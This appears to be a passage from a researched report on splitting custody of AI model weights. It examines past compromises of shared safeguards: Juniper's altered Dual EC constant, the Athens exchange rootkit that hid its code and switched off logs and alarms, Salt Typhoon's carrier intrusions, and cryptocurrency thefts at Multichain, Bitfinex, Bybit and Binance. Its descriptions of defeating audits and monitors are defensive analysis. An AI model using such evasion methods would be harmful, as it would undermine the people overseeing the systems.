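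The second generator was the only one of the four that did not depend on anyone being honest about *Q*. If it had run, it would have protected customers from all the known attacks on Dual EC, whether *Q* came from the NSA, Juniper or the intruder. But the routine that was supposed to run it contained the fault that disabled it, and both arrived in the same release. A safeguard is less useful if the same people build it and the dangerous component, and nobody else checks that it works.

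Juniper didn't check either, even after the Snowden leaks. In October 2013 it assured customers that they were safe because ScreenOS used Juniper's own points and passed the output through X9.31. Both statements were false. Its current releases had contained the intruder's *Q* for about a year, and X9.31 had not run in the default configuration since 2008. Testing the finished product could not have exposed the new *Q*, because output generated with it looks as random as output generated with the old one. Finding the change required comparing the source code with an earlier version.

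If several weight custodians protect their connections with the same vendor's device, one altered constant could expose them all. Secret sharing also depends on random numbers. In the earlier example of a secret hidden by the line 7 + 3x, the first holder's share is 10. If that holder can predict the slope of 3, they can subtract it from 10 to get the secret, 7, without a second share. The proof that one share reveals nothing about the secret assumes that the slope is unpredictable.

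### Who wanted Dual EC in ScreenOS

The changes to the software are well established, because anyone with the old releases can examine them. The claims about who was responsible rest mostly on anonymous sources and statements by Juniper.

In 2021 members of Congress wrote that Juniper had confirmed adding Dual EC "at the request of a customer" (Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch, *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*). The company refused to tell them who the customer was or whether it was a government agency. Juniper's published letter of July 2020 does not mention a customer. But Menn (2020), in *Spy agency ducks questions about 'back doors' in tech products*, reported a 2016 message in which Juniper told the researcher Andy Isaacson that Dual EC had been a "customer requirement". He also reported that Juniper had never investigated why it installed the algorithm.

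Bloomberg identified the customer as the US Department of Defense, the NSA's parent agency. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees said the department had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. The department declined to discuss the matter. The report is credible because the four sources agree with each other and with Juniper's earlier message, but no contract or other document confirming it has become public.

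Even if it is true, it does not show that the NSA could read traffic from NetScreen devices. Juniper used a different *Q* from the NSA's, which would have locked the agency out if it held only the *d* for the official *Q*. The NSA could have used the back door in ScreenOS only if it had supplied or otherwise influenced Juniper's *Q*, and Juniper has never explained how it generated that point. The members of Congress asked the NSA whether it had requested different values for *P* and *Q*. Wyden later said the agency had refused to answer questions about its role.

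### Who replaced it

Juniper blamed the break-in on "a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" but did not name the country. Two people familiar with the case told Menn that investigators had concluded it was China. Bloomberg named APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

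According to the same sources, the hackers first stole a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. Juniper noticed the theft but missed the hackers' return soon afterwards, when they reached the server where the company prepared new releases and changed *Q* there. Juniper thought the 2012 break-in and another in 2014 were separate attempts to steal trade secrets, and it played down both when it reported them to the FBI and the Defense Department.

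Bloomberg's sources said the hackers added the master password in 2014, but the researchers dated the first release containing it to April 2013. They took their dates from files, release notes and Juniper's website, which did not agree exactly. A state was probably responsible, and China is the leading suspect, but the public has not seen the evidence for blaming APT 5.

### What the NSA has not explained

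The case against the NSA over the standard itself is stronger. The agency designed Dual EC, supplied its points and pressed NIST to approve it. A leaked memo called the effort to get the algorithm through the standards bodies "a challenge in finesse". The NSA also paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in a widely used software package, as Reuters reported in 2013. RSA said it would never knowingly have installed a back door. The NSA very probably knew the *d* for the official *Q*, although nobody outside the agency has seen the number.

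In 2018 NSA officials told Wyden's staff about a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC. When his office asked for it, the agency said it could not find the document.

A discovery in October 2026 cleared up a different suspicion about the NSA. The curve that ScreenOS used, called P-256, came from an unexplained starting number, or seed, that the agency had provided in the 1990s. Some people feared that the NSA had picked the seed to get a weak curve. According to a popular story, an NSA mathematician had produced the seeds from a joke sentence and then forgotten the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explained the seeds as "just timestamps".

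Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by writing his own version of the program. The NSA had fed the time of day into a standard random number routine and tried one seed after another until it got a suitable curve. For P-256, the time was 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd the program tried. The program had accepted an earlier seed from the same run, and it is still unclear why the NSA did not publish that one. But even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 candidate curves the program found from that second, it would have had only about a billion options, too few to find a curve with a rare hidden weakness.

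This removes a doubt about the curve but not about *Q*, which the NSA chose separately. According to a NIST cryptographer's later review, cited by the members of Congress, the NSA told NIST in 2005 only that it had selected the official *Q* in a "secure, classified way".

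## Hijacked wiretapping functions: Vodafone Greece and later telephone carriers

Whoever changed Juniper's constant may have taken over an existing secret backdoor. Telephone companies openly maintain a similar way in, the lawful interception function, which lets authorities tap calls under a legal order. In 2004 intruders switched on this function at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier, and used it to tap the prime minister's calls. Twenty years later, American officials found that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into at least nine US carriers and, at several of them, into the systems that hold wiretap requests.

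### The two halves of a wiretap

A mobile phone encrypts a call only as far as the nearest base station. Inside the carrier's network, the call travels unencrypted through exchanges, the large computers that connect one line to another. An exchange is therefore a convenient place for the police, or anyone else who can control it, to listen to calls.

Vodafone Greece used AXE exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, reconstructed the case from hundreds of pages of testimony to the Greek parliament. They explain that two components share the work of a legal wiretap:

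- The remote-control equipment subsystem (RES) is part of the exchange and does the tapping. When a listed phone is in a call, the RES copies the conversation and sends the copy to a line that the police use.
- The interception management system (IMS) handles the orders. When a court order arrives, a Vodafone employee enters it in the IMS, which starts the tap and keeps a record.

Each component has its own list. BadCyber's *The great Greek wiretapping affair* explains that an auditor can compare the lists to confirm that every active tap was properly ordered. If the IMS lists 12 orders and the exchange is tapping 13 phones, one tap is unauthorised.

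Ericsson sold the IMS as an optional extra, and Vodafone had not bought it. But in early 2003 Vodafone upgraded its exchanges to a new software release that included the RES, which Ericsson pointed out in an accompanying letter. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Schneier (2006) in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, an operator would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for more hardware, software and passwords to use the feature. Vodafone's exchanges therefore contained software for tapping calls, but Vodafone had no system for recording who had ordered a tap. It ordered the missing software in October 2005, seven months after the scandal reached the government.

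### What the rogue software did

The intruders registered their first prepaid phones in June 2004. They installed their software on three exchanges between 4 and 10 August, just before the Olympic Games opened in Athens. They added a fourth exchange in October but apparently used it only for two test numbers the following January.

An AXE exchange is designed to accept new code while it is running, because a restart would cut off calls, including emergency calls. Its software had about 1,760 blocks, each with spare memory for corrections. To change an instruction, a technician replaces it with a jump to the spare memory and puts the new instructions there. The intruders used this ordinary repair method to alter 29 blocks, adding about 6,500 lines of code.

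The software made the RES copy calls directly, without an order from the IMS. According to Schneier's *More on Greek Wiretapping*, the copies went to 14 prepaid phones, on which the intruders could listen to the calls and probably record them. These "shadow phones" also received text messages giving the callers' locations. The roughly 100 people affected included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, senior naval staff, peace activists and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unknown how many calls the intruders heard.

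The intruders used most of their programming skill to hide the operation. They altered the exchange's command for listing active blocks so that it left out the ones involved in the tapping. Technicians normally check the existing code before an upgrade, and Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had falsified that check too. The intruders could also type a harmless command with extra spaces at the end to switch off the exchange's log and the alarm that should have sounded when the log stopped.

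The missing IMS made unauthorised taps easier to run, but buying it might not have exposed these taps. The IMS audit relies on the exchange's official register of taps, and the intruders kept their numbers in memory hidden from the rest of the exchange. The two lists an auditor compared would have matched, and neither would have included the prime minister's number. DigiNotar had a similar weakness because it kept its certificate logs on servers the intruder controlled. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software, which intruders in the exchange could not alter.

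In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis reports that the American security researcher Matt Blaze saw the affair as evidence that built-in interception functions attract abuse. Steven Bellovin, another American security researcher, agreed but put more emphasis on logging and procedure, both of which Spinellis had found severely lacking. The built-in function saved the intruders from having to write their own system for copying calls, and weak logging let them use it for months.

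### Four parties with partial views

At least four parties had some part in securing a Greek phone call. They had different owners and duties, and there is no proof that the intruders controlled any of them as an organisation.

| Party | Role | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | Supplied the exchanges and both interception components | Copies of an exchange's memory, once Vodafone asked for help |
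| Intracom Telecom | Athens firm that wrote much of the AXE software under contract | How the software worked, and who passed through the gates of its campus, where one of the tapped exchanges stood |
| Vodafone Greece | Ran the exchanges | Block lists, code checks and logs, some of which the intruders had falsified or switched off, and its own call and billing records |
| Greek authorities | Issued legal orders and supervised privacy | Their own orders |

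The authorities could not detect the illegal taps by checking interception orders, because the intruders never submitted any. The independent privacy regulator, ADAE, had existed only since 2003. A decree setting out the procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, the day Vodafone told the government about the taps.

Ericsson had the knowledge to find the software and did so within weeks of examining the memory copies, but it looked only because text messages had failed and Vodafone wanted to know why.

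Vodafone had the best chance of noticing earlier. Whenever a tapped phone was on a call, the exchange also opened a connection to a shadow phone. A statistical comparison of call records might have revealed that pattern, and telephone companies already ran such analyses to study their customers. Prevelakis and Spinellis complain that marketing departments ran them when security staff should have done so too.

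The intruders needed control of only a few exchanges and did not have to corrupt all four parties. The other three parties were independent, but this gave little protection because none of them was responsible for checking what the exchanges were doing. Separate ownership of weight custodians would likewise be of limited use if each custodian could see only its own logs.

### Who tapped the Greek government

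The case is still unsolved, partly because Vodafone mishandled the investigation and lost important evidence. There are three main explanations, and more than one could be true, since an outside service could have recruited an insider.

Someone at Vodafone may have carried out the intrusion or helped, since an employee could have made the early stages much easier. Suspicion fell on Costas Tsalikidis, the head of network planning, who died in an apparent suicide the day after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the removal of the software. His family's lawyer rejects that account of his death and believes Tsalikidis had discovered the tapping. Nobody has established a connection between Tsalikidis and the intruders. The intruders could also have worked remotely. According to a state report, the last person to access the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge.

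The shadow phones made no calls after 4 March 2005, the day Ericsson told Vodafone about the rogue software. Vodafone did not locate the software until 7 March. Prevelakis and Spinellis think that switching it off alerted the intruders. The calls had stopped before then, which suggests that someone may have leaked the discovery to them, but a few days without calls could also be chance.

Another explanation involves Intracom. Few people could program an AXE exchange, but The Register noted that the necessary skills existed in Athens because Ericsson had outsourced so much work there. Many past and present Intracom developers had these skills, so the skills alone don't identify who wrote the software. Intracom was also a big supplier to OTE, the dominant Greek carrier, which was majority state-owned. In theory, the company might have wanted to know whether the new government would cancel its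 deals, but this motive is speculation.

The third suspect is American intelligence. The US agencies had the expertise, and fear of an attack on the Olympics would explain why Arabs and anti-authoritarian groups were among the targets. The shadow phones' locations matched apartments and other property that the US embassy controlled. In 2015 Greek judicial authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former embassy official, after investigators linked some of the phones to the embassy. This is the only explanation supported by evidence about the phones, and it is the most likely of the three. But a warrant requires much less proof than a conviction, and the link to the embassy does not establish who wrote or installed the software.

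### One campaign in nine American carriers

Unlike the Athens intruders, who tapped a single company's exchanges, the campaign known as Salt Typhoon reached many competing companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for hacking groups that it believes the Chinese state sponsors. US officials began investigating the intrusions in the late spring and early summer of 2024, and the press disclosed them later that year.

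The official count of compromised American carriers rose slowly. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, mentioned only "multiple" companies. On 4 December the White House said there were at least eight, according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024). At the end of that month it added a ninth, discovered after the government told carriers what traces to look for, according to The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*. The number was still "at least nine" in November 2026, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

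Some reports give much higher numbers because they count different things. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) put the total at around 80 telecom providers in the United States and abroad. The FBI's figure of more than 200 American companies, reported in SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025), covers businesses of all kinds.

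More than nine carriers may have been hacked. The ninth was identified only because it had new guidance, and the White House warned that the full scope might never be known because the hackers had erased traces and companies had kept poor logs.

### What the intruders reached

According to the joint statement, the intruders stole customers' call records, gained access to the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Press reports put the number of people whose communications were accessed at about 150. The intruders' targets included the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates in the presidential election.

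Early coverage focused on the wiretap systems that carriers must maintain under the 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. A senior FBI official later said that these systems were one of several targets and that the intruders did not always enter through them. At two of the carriers, forensic evidence showed that the intruders had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. Defense One (2025) reported that the intruders breached wiretap systems at several carriers.

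These systems hold wiretap requests, which can include orders against suspected foreign agents. A foreign intelligence service that reads them may learn which of its people the FBI is watching. The joint statement describes the copying of information about court-ordered requests and does not mention new taps, whereas the intruders in Athens used lawful interception functions to run their own taps.

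### Known flaws and trusted connections

The fullest official account of the methods is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in August 2025 and agencies from a dozen other countries endorsed. It dates the activity to at least 2021. The intruders had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws in routers and other equipment at the edge of a network, and the agencies had not seen them use previously unknown ones. One of the listed flaws, in Cisco routers, dated from 2018. Defense One noted that suppliers had issued fixes for such flaws but that many carriers never installed them.

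Once inside a router, the intruders could record administrators' logins crossing the network and use them to enter more machines. Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, said that at one carrier a single administrator's account gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

Carriers have to exchange traffic, so they maintain direct links and often trust what arrives over them. The advisory also describes the intruders using these links to move from one compromised network into those of other companies. They could use a device as a stepping stone even if they had no interest in its owner.

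The carriers bought equipment from the same few makers, neglected the same repairs and had connections to each other. Any of these shared weaknesses could defeat a threshold by allowing several carriers to be compromised together, without a secret agreement between the companies or disloyalty by their staff. But the intruders did not use the same method against the whole industry. A person familiar with the investigation told Nextgov/FCW that they were "not locked into a single playbook", and the agencies still called the first point of entry a critical gap in their knowledge.

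Responsibility for the campaign is better established than in the Athens case. The advisory linked the activity to at least three Chinese companies that supply China's army and Ministry of State Security. The US Treasury had already sanctioned one of them, Sichuan Juxinhe, for direct involvement, according to Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2025). China denies responsibility. It is less certain that a single team did everything, because the agencies say the activity they describe only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. "One actor" may therefore mean one state with several contractors.

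### The position in late 2026

In December 2024 the FBI and CISA could not confirm that the carriers had expelled the intruders. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). He estimated that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries.

That same month the FBI found an intruder in one of its own surveillance systems. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026) reported that the system held records of court-ordered monitoring, including logs of the numbers dialled from particular phones. In Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said the breach had exposed phone numbers, probably those of people under surveillance.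 The intruder had used the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor, according to a notice to Congress quoted by Insurance Journal (2026). Investigators suspect a link to China, but the notice named no culprit, and the link to Salt Typhoon is unproven. If the same state was behind both breaches, it had found information about American wiretaps both at the carriers that conduct them and at the agency that requests them.

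In August 2026 a House of Representatives inquiry found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite earlier government crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. Traffic can cross a network without its owner's involvement, so the routing is weak evidence that the owner took part.

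Gallagher reported in November that CISA had withheld a 2022 report warning of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the intrusions. That is uncertain, partly because one weakness the report described was in SS7, an old protocol that carriers use to route calls and messages between networks. A former official said the hackers used SS7 for early reconnaissance but not to break in. Rules forcing carriers to repair their routers might have done more to prevent the intrusions.

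### Whether Salt Typhoon is the closest modern case

Among break-ins, Salt Typhoon comes closer to a joint compromise of custodians than the cases in the earlier sections. The attacker who probably breached both Comodo and DigiNotar did so months apart, whereas the Salt Typhoon intruders had long-term access to several competing carriers. When the number of carriers known to be breached reached nine, officials could not rule out that the intruders were still inside. Regularly renewing shares would not have helped against an intruder who was still present.

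Unlike joint custodians, the carriers had not been asked to protect a secret together. A call usually needs only one or two carriers, and an eavesdropper inside one of them may be able to collect everything about it. The intruders therefore never had to coordinate access to a required minimum number of companies, and the case does not show that they could have done so on demand.

The other difference is how far the intruders got. Entering a carrier's network is much easier than reaching its best-protected system, which is where a careful custodian would keep its share of a model. If nine custodians had each held one share, with a threshold of five, an intruder in all nine office networks might still have had no shares. The more relevant number is how many carriers lost control of their wiretap systems, which should have been among the best guarded. The public evidence supports "several",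 but describes how intruders reached those systems at only two carriers.

Carriers are also easier to attack than a specialised custodian would be, since they run huge networks full of old equipment that must stay connected to the outside world. But they were not all equally exposed. T-Mobile's security staff searched for suspicious activity for months and caught the intruders early. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), the head of security and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable. A vigilant company can keep its own share of a secret safe, but the secret is protected only if enough other companies do the same.

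The August 2025 advisory warned that when defenders of one network respond to an intrusion, the attackers may hide their access to others. It recommended working out the full extent of the access before removing all of it at once. The intruders also broke into mail servers and administrators' accounts to watch for signs that they had been noticed. Custodians who discovered a shared intruder would therefore need a way to warn each other that did not depend on their ordinary email.

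## Shared custody under one hand: Multichain, Bitfinex and BitGo

Cryptocurrency custody is the nearest working parallel to splitting the weights of an AI model. Companies that hold cryptocurrency routinely guard a secret together, which the telephone carriers that Salt Typhoon entered had never agreed to do. Anyone who has the private key to a wallet can spend what is in it, usually irreversibly, so many companies split the key among several computers or require several keys for each payment. They have to keep the pieces accessible because customers expect to withdraw money at any hour. If a thief gets through, the transfers appear on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read.

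Three well-known thefts got around the division in different ways. At Multichain, a service for moving coins between blockchains, one man's cloud account apparently controlled every computer that held a share of the key. At Bitfinex, an exchange, a second company was supposed to approve withdrawals but seems to have approved every request it received. At Bybit, another exchange, the attackers altered the web page that all the signers relied on to see what they were signing.

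### Several keys or one divided key

Custodians use two main methods. A multisignature wallet has several complete keys, and a threshold number of them must sign each payment. In multi-party computation (MPC), a single key stays split among several computers, called nodes, which together produce one ordinary signature.

Outsiders can check more about a multisignature wallet than about an MPC wallet. With multisignature, the ledger normally shows how many keys signed a payment, though not who held them. An MPC wallet leaves a single signature, which looks the same whether it came from 20 nodes on five continents or from one laptop. Customers of an MPC custodian therefore have to take its word for how many nodes there are and who runs them.

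### Multichain's nodes

Multichain ran a bridge between blockchains. A customer sends a coin to the bridge, which locks it up and issues a token of the same value on another blockchain. Whoever returns the token gets the original coin back, so the token is worth something only as long as the bridge still has the coin.

The Fantom Foundation, which runs one of the blockchains that Multichain connected, later sued the company in Singapore. *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Faizal, 2024) lists the terms of the user agreement on which Fantom relied, including that MPC nodes "incapable of one-person control" ran the bridge.

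On 14 July 2023 Multichain's team published a very different description. The news sites The Block and Blockworks, in *Multichain*, reported the team's account of the preceding weeks:

1. On 21 May Chinese police detained the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, and took his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases (lists of words from which a wallet's key can be rebuilt).
2. All the node servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account. The people who normally signed transactions lost their access, and the team could not repair faults in the bridge.
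3. In early June the engineers got in with information stored on Zhaojun's home computer, and fixed the faults.
4. On 7 July someone moved a large part of the customers' coins to unknown wallets. Zhaojun's sister found that the cloud account had recorded a login from Kunming, a city in south-west China.
5. On 9 July the sister moved the remaining coins to new wallets that she controlled, and told the team.
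6. On 13 July the police detained her too. The team had no money and no further information, and closed the business.

The first outflow was about $130 million, but the size of the second is less clear. The Block put it at $220 million, but the Fantom Foundation later put the losses across all blockchains at "over $210 million", so The Block's figure may cover both outflows. A common estimate for the second alone is $107 million.

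If the team's account is right, the threshold gave customers no protection. The sister could move everything that was left without anyone else's agreement, and whoever logged in from Kunming had apparently done the same two days earlier. The scheme was also meant to keep working if it lost a holder, but one man's arrest locked out the whole team. If separate operators had run the nodes, his arrest would have disabled one node at most.

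That failure in May was a warning, but customers did not know what had caused it. Multichain first cited "force majeure", then said it could not reach its chief executive. It disclosed his arrest 54 days after it happened, a week after the first outflow, and said local law had prevented earlier disclosure. Everyone could see the transfers on the day they happened. The public learned that one account controlled the nodes only because the police had arrested its owner.

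### What is proven about Multichain

The transfers are certain, because anyone can look them up. The single cloud account is very likely real, because the team had no obvious reason to invent something that embarrassed it and helped Fantom's lawsuit. But the evidence is the company's own statement, and no independent inspection of the servers seems to have become public.

Nobody has established who took the first $130 million. Blockworks wrote that Zhaojun and his sister were responsible, but the team said he had already been in custody for almost seven weeks and she discovered the login afterwards. The analysis firm Chainalysis suspected an inside job. Michael Kong, who heads the Fantom Foundation, hired a Chinese law firm to investigate and at first thought the local police might have extorted the money. He saw no motive for Zhaojun to steal it, since the business looked legitimate. The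 police had the devices and recovery phrases. DL News reported that Kong had changed his mind by the time of the Singapore ruling a year later.

An unpaid loan described in the judgment supports the suspicion that Multichain was in trouble before the arrest. Fantom regularly lent Multichain FTM coins and normally got the equivalent back within a day or two, or a week at the latest. More than 250 million FTM had passed between them in this way. On 14 April 2023 Fantom sent another 4.175 million, which Multichain never returned, so the repayment was about a month overdue when the police detained Zhaojun. Fantom also told the court that a second Multichain company, with the same director and shareholder as the first, had appeared just before the July outflow. Fantom believed that some of the money might have gone to that company.

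The court did not test any of this. Multichain never answered the claim, so Fantom won by default in January 2024. Six months later, Faizal awarded Fantom about $2.2 million. He wrote that the facts in his judgment were mainly Fantom's assertions and that he was "not making any finding on the merits". The ruling still strengthened suspicions of an inside job, according to DL News' *Singapore court ruling fans suspicions*. The ruling alone was no reason for more suspicion, because a default judgment shows only that the defendant failed to appear. Fantom's larger aim was to have a court-appointed liquidator wind up Multichain and, if possible, trace the money.

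An insider, a corrupt policeman or an outside hacker would have needed control of only one account, the same one in each case, to take the money. For split custody, that matters more than who took it.

### Two of three keys at Bitfinex

Bitfinex used multisignature wallets that it had set up with BitGo, an American security company. Each wallet had three keys, and a withdrawal needed signatures from two of them. Bitfinex held one key for daily use and another as a backup, and BitGo held the third. Normally, Bitfinex signed a withdrawal and sent it to BitGo, which completed it by adding the second signature.

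The wallet required any two of three keys. Bitfinex held two and BitGo held the third. This was a sensible precaution because it let Bitfinex recover the money if BitGo went out of business, but it also meant that a thief who got both of Bitfinex's keys could move the money without BitGo. A thief who got only one of them still needed BitGo's signature.

On 2 August 2016 a thief moved 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, out of these wallets in more than 2,000 transactions. Nobody noticed during the theft, which took a little over three hours according to OCCRP's *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack* (2023).

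The cause remained disputed for years. One of Bitfinex's owners commissioned an investigation from Ledger Labs, a Canadian consultancy, but never published the result. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, obtained a version almost seven years after the theft. The main accounts differ as follows:

| Account | What went wrong | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger Labs | Bitfinex kept two of three keys on one device and did not adopt controls that BitGo had proposed | OCCRP could not corroborate the findings |
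| Bitfinex | Other companies were negligent, and Ledger Labs' analysis is "incomplete" and "incorrect" | Bitfinex had not published an account of its own |
| BitGo | BitGo's servers showed no sign of a breach | A server can work properly and still approve a theft |
| US prosecutors | Ilya Lichtenstein broke into Bitfinex's network and authorised the transfers from there | The case was about the thief, not about which company had been careless |

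BitGo issued its denial soon after the theft. When OCCRP asked about the Ledger Labs report in 2023, BitGo declined to comment but did not dispute the findings.

The prosecutors' account has the best support, because Lichtenstein confirmed it. US agents had arrested him and his wife, Heather Morgan, in 2022 for laundering some of the coins. In August 2023, a few months after OCCRP's article, he pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy and admitted that he had carried out the hack. He had also gone back into Bitfinex's network to delete login credentials and logs. This fits another of Ledger Labs' criticisms, that Bitfinex kept no record of server activity outside the servers themselves. DigiNotar had made the same mistake with its certificate logs. Agents found the keys to most of the stolen coins in Lichtenstein's online account and recovered bitcoin worth $3.6 billion at 2022 prices.

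### Whether BitGo approved the theft

If Lichtenstein took both of Bitfinex's signing keys, he did not need BitGo, so BitGo's reliability is irrelevant. If he took only one, BitGo's system must have signed more than 2,000 fraudulent withdrawals.

OCCRP's summary of the Ledger Labs report fits both readings. It says that two of the three "keys" were on one device, but also that the hacker took two "security tokens" and used them to raise the daily transaction limit in less than a minute. One token belonged to a general "admin" email address and the other to "giancarlo", which OCCRP connects to Bitfinex's chief financial officer, Giancarlo Devasini. (The report did not blame him.) Tokens tied to email addresses sound more like administrators' logins than keys for signing bitcoin transactions. The raised limit also suggests logins, since a thief with two signing keys could have sent the coins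 directly to the bitcoin network without raising a limit in anyone's software.

BitGo therefore probably did sign, because the requests came with valid credentials from its customer and stayed within a limit that the customer appeared to have just raised. BitGo's statement that nobody had broken into its servers can also be true.

A cosigner can fail in two ways. It may be compromised, so that an attacker has its key or controls its computers, or it may be honest and secure but sign everything that arrives in the right format. The customer loses the money either way, but better locks, staff checks and key storage help only against the first kind of failure. The second is also harder to see in advance, because an inspection of the cosigner would find nothing wrong.

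A cosigner adds real protection only if it has grounds for refusing that an attacker inside the customer's network cannot remove. A limit is not enough if the customer's own login can raise it immediately. The limit would have been more useful if any increase had taken effect only after a day, or after a phone call to someone at Bitfinex. Ledger Labs also noted that Bitfinex had no withdrawal whitelist, which restricts payments to approved addresses. The withdrawals ran at 11 a minute for three hours, and even a crude alarm for unusual activity might have stopped them sooner.

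But a strict cosigner would delay many honest withdrawals, because an exchange's customers send money to new addresses all the time. Customers want their money quickly, so both companies had a commercial reason to keep BitGo's approval fast, which favored automating it.

### Bybit's signers and the altered web page

On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff looked at what they were signing and approved a transfer that seemed routine. It was from a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline in normal use. The wallet needed at least three signers, according to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The attackers took everything it held, about $1.46 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

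Bybit managed the wallet with Safe{Wallet}, a widely used product from the company Safe. Each signer opened Safe's web page, read the details of the transaction and approved it. The signature covered the transaction data that the page prepared, which could differ from what it displayed.

The theft went as follows:

1. Hackers from North Korea's Lazarus Group took over the computer of a developer at Safe, as the security firm Sygnia found in an interim investigation described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). They worked during the developer's normal office hours to avoid attention, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.
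2. On 19 February they replaced a piece of code on Safe's website. The new code acted only on Bybit's wallets, so Safe's other customers had no chance of noticing it.
3. Just under 47 hours later, by the times in Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*, Bybit's signers opened their routine transfer. The page showed them the transaction they expected and gave them a different one to sign.
4. The signers approved it. What they had signed gave the attackers control of the program that governed the wallet, so the attackers could then empty it without asking for more signatures.
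5. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers removed their code from Safe's website.

The altered code survived in Chrome's cache, which stores copies of pages the browser has loaded, Sikder (2025) reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. Without those copies, it would have been much harder to prove where the fault lay. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had infected several signers' devices. This was a reasonable guess, since an infected laptop and an infected website look the same to a signer. Five days later, Sygnia traced the attack to Safe's systems. It had found no compromise of Bybit's systems, and Safe confirmed the finding, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

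The correction matters when estimating how hard it is to defeat a threshold. The attackers needed to compromise only one developer's computer at Safe, a supplier, to get all three signatures through its website. Safe held none of the keys, so it did not count towards the threshold. Under Trail of Bits's account, the attackers would have broken into one signer's device after another, as the security model assumes they must.

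Adding signers would not have helped, since a fourth or tenth person would have read the same false description. Bybit needed at least one signer who used software from a different source to check what the transaction would do. The attackers would then have had to corrupt that software too, and make it give the same false description. Reliance on a single source was also the weakness at Juniper, where the product's safeguard and its dangerous component came from one supplier and failed together.

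### Binance in October 2026

The Bybit theft was the largest in cryptocurrency history until 29 October 2026, when attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes. The attackers got Binance's own systems to sign the payments. Binance found no evidence that any private key had leaked, according to *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026).

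Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, summarised Binance's investigation of the theft. In September a software engineer took part in a fake job interview and downloaded an "assignment" that contained malicious code. The attackers reached two more computers from the engineer's, and by 29 October they had got into the tools that manage Binance's wallets. They used stolen staff credentials to send requests to an internal signing service, which signed them. The FBI blamed North Korea, whose government denies responsibility. Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts to break in that year.

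*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) uses public ledgers to reconstruct how the attackers emptied the biggest Ethereum wallet. The wallet held 64 different assets, and moving them separately would have taken 64 signatures. But since 2025 an Ethereum wallet has been able to sign an authorisation to follow a program's instructions from then on, so the attackers wrote a program that accepted commands only from them.

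An authorisation works only if it carries the wallet's next transaction number. That number kept changing because the wallet was constantly paying customers, so the attackers obtained 50 signed authorisations, each with a different upcoming number. Only one matched. A few minutes later, the attackers took about $2.53 billion in a single transaction.

The signing service had therefore signed 50 almost identical requests to hand over a wallet holding more than $2.5 billion. No legitimate withdrawal looks like that, and a signer that checked the content of requests could have refused the first. Donnelly adds that changing the wallet's key would not have cancelled the authorisation. Renewing the shares of a divided key has the same limitation, because it cannot undo what the holders have already signed.

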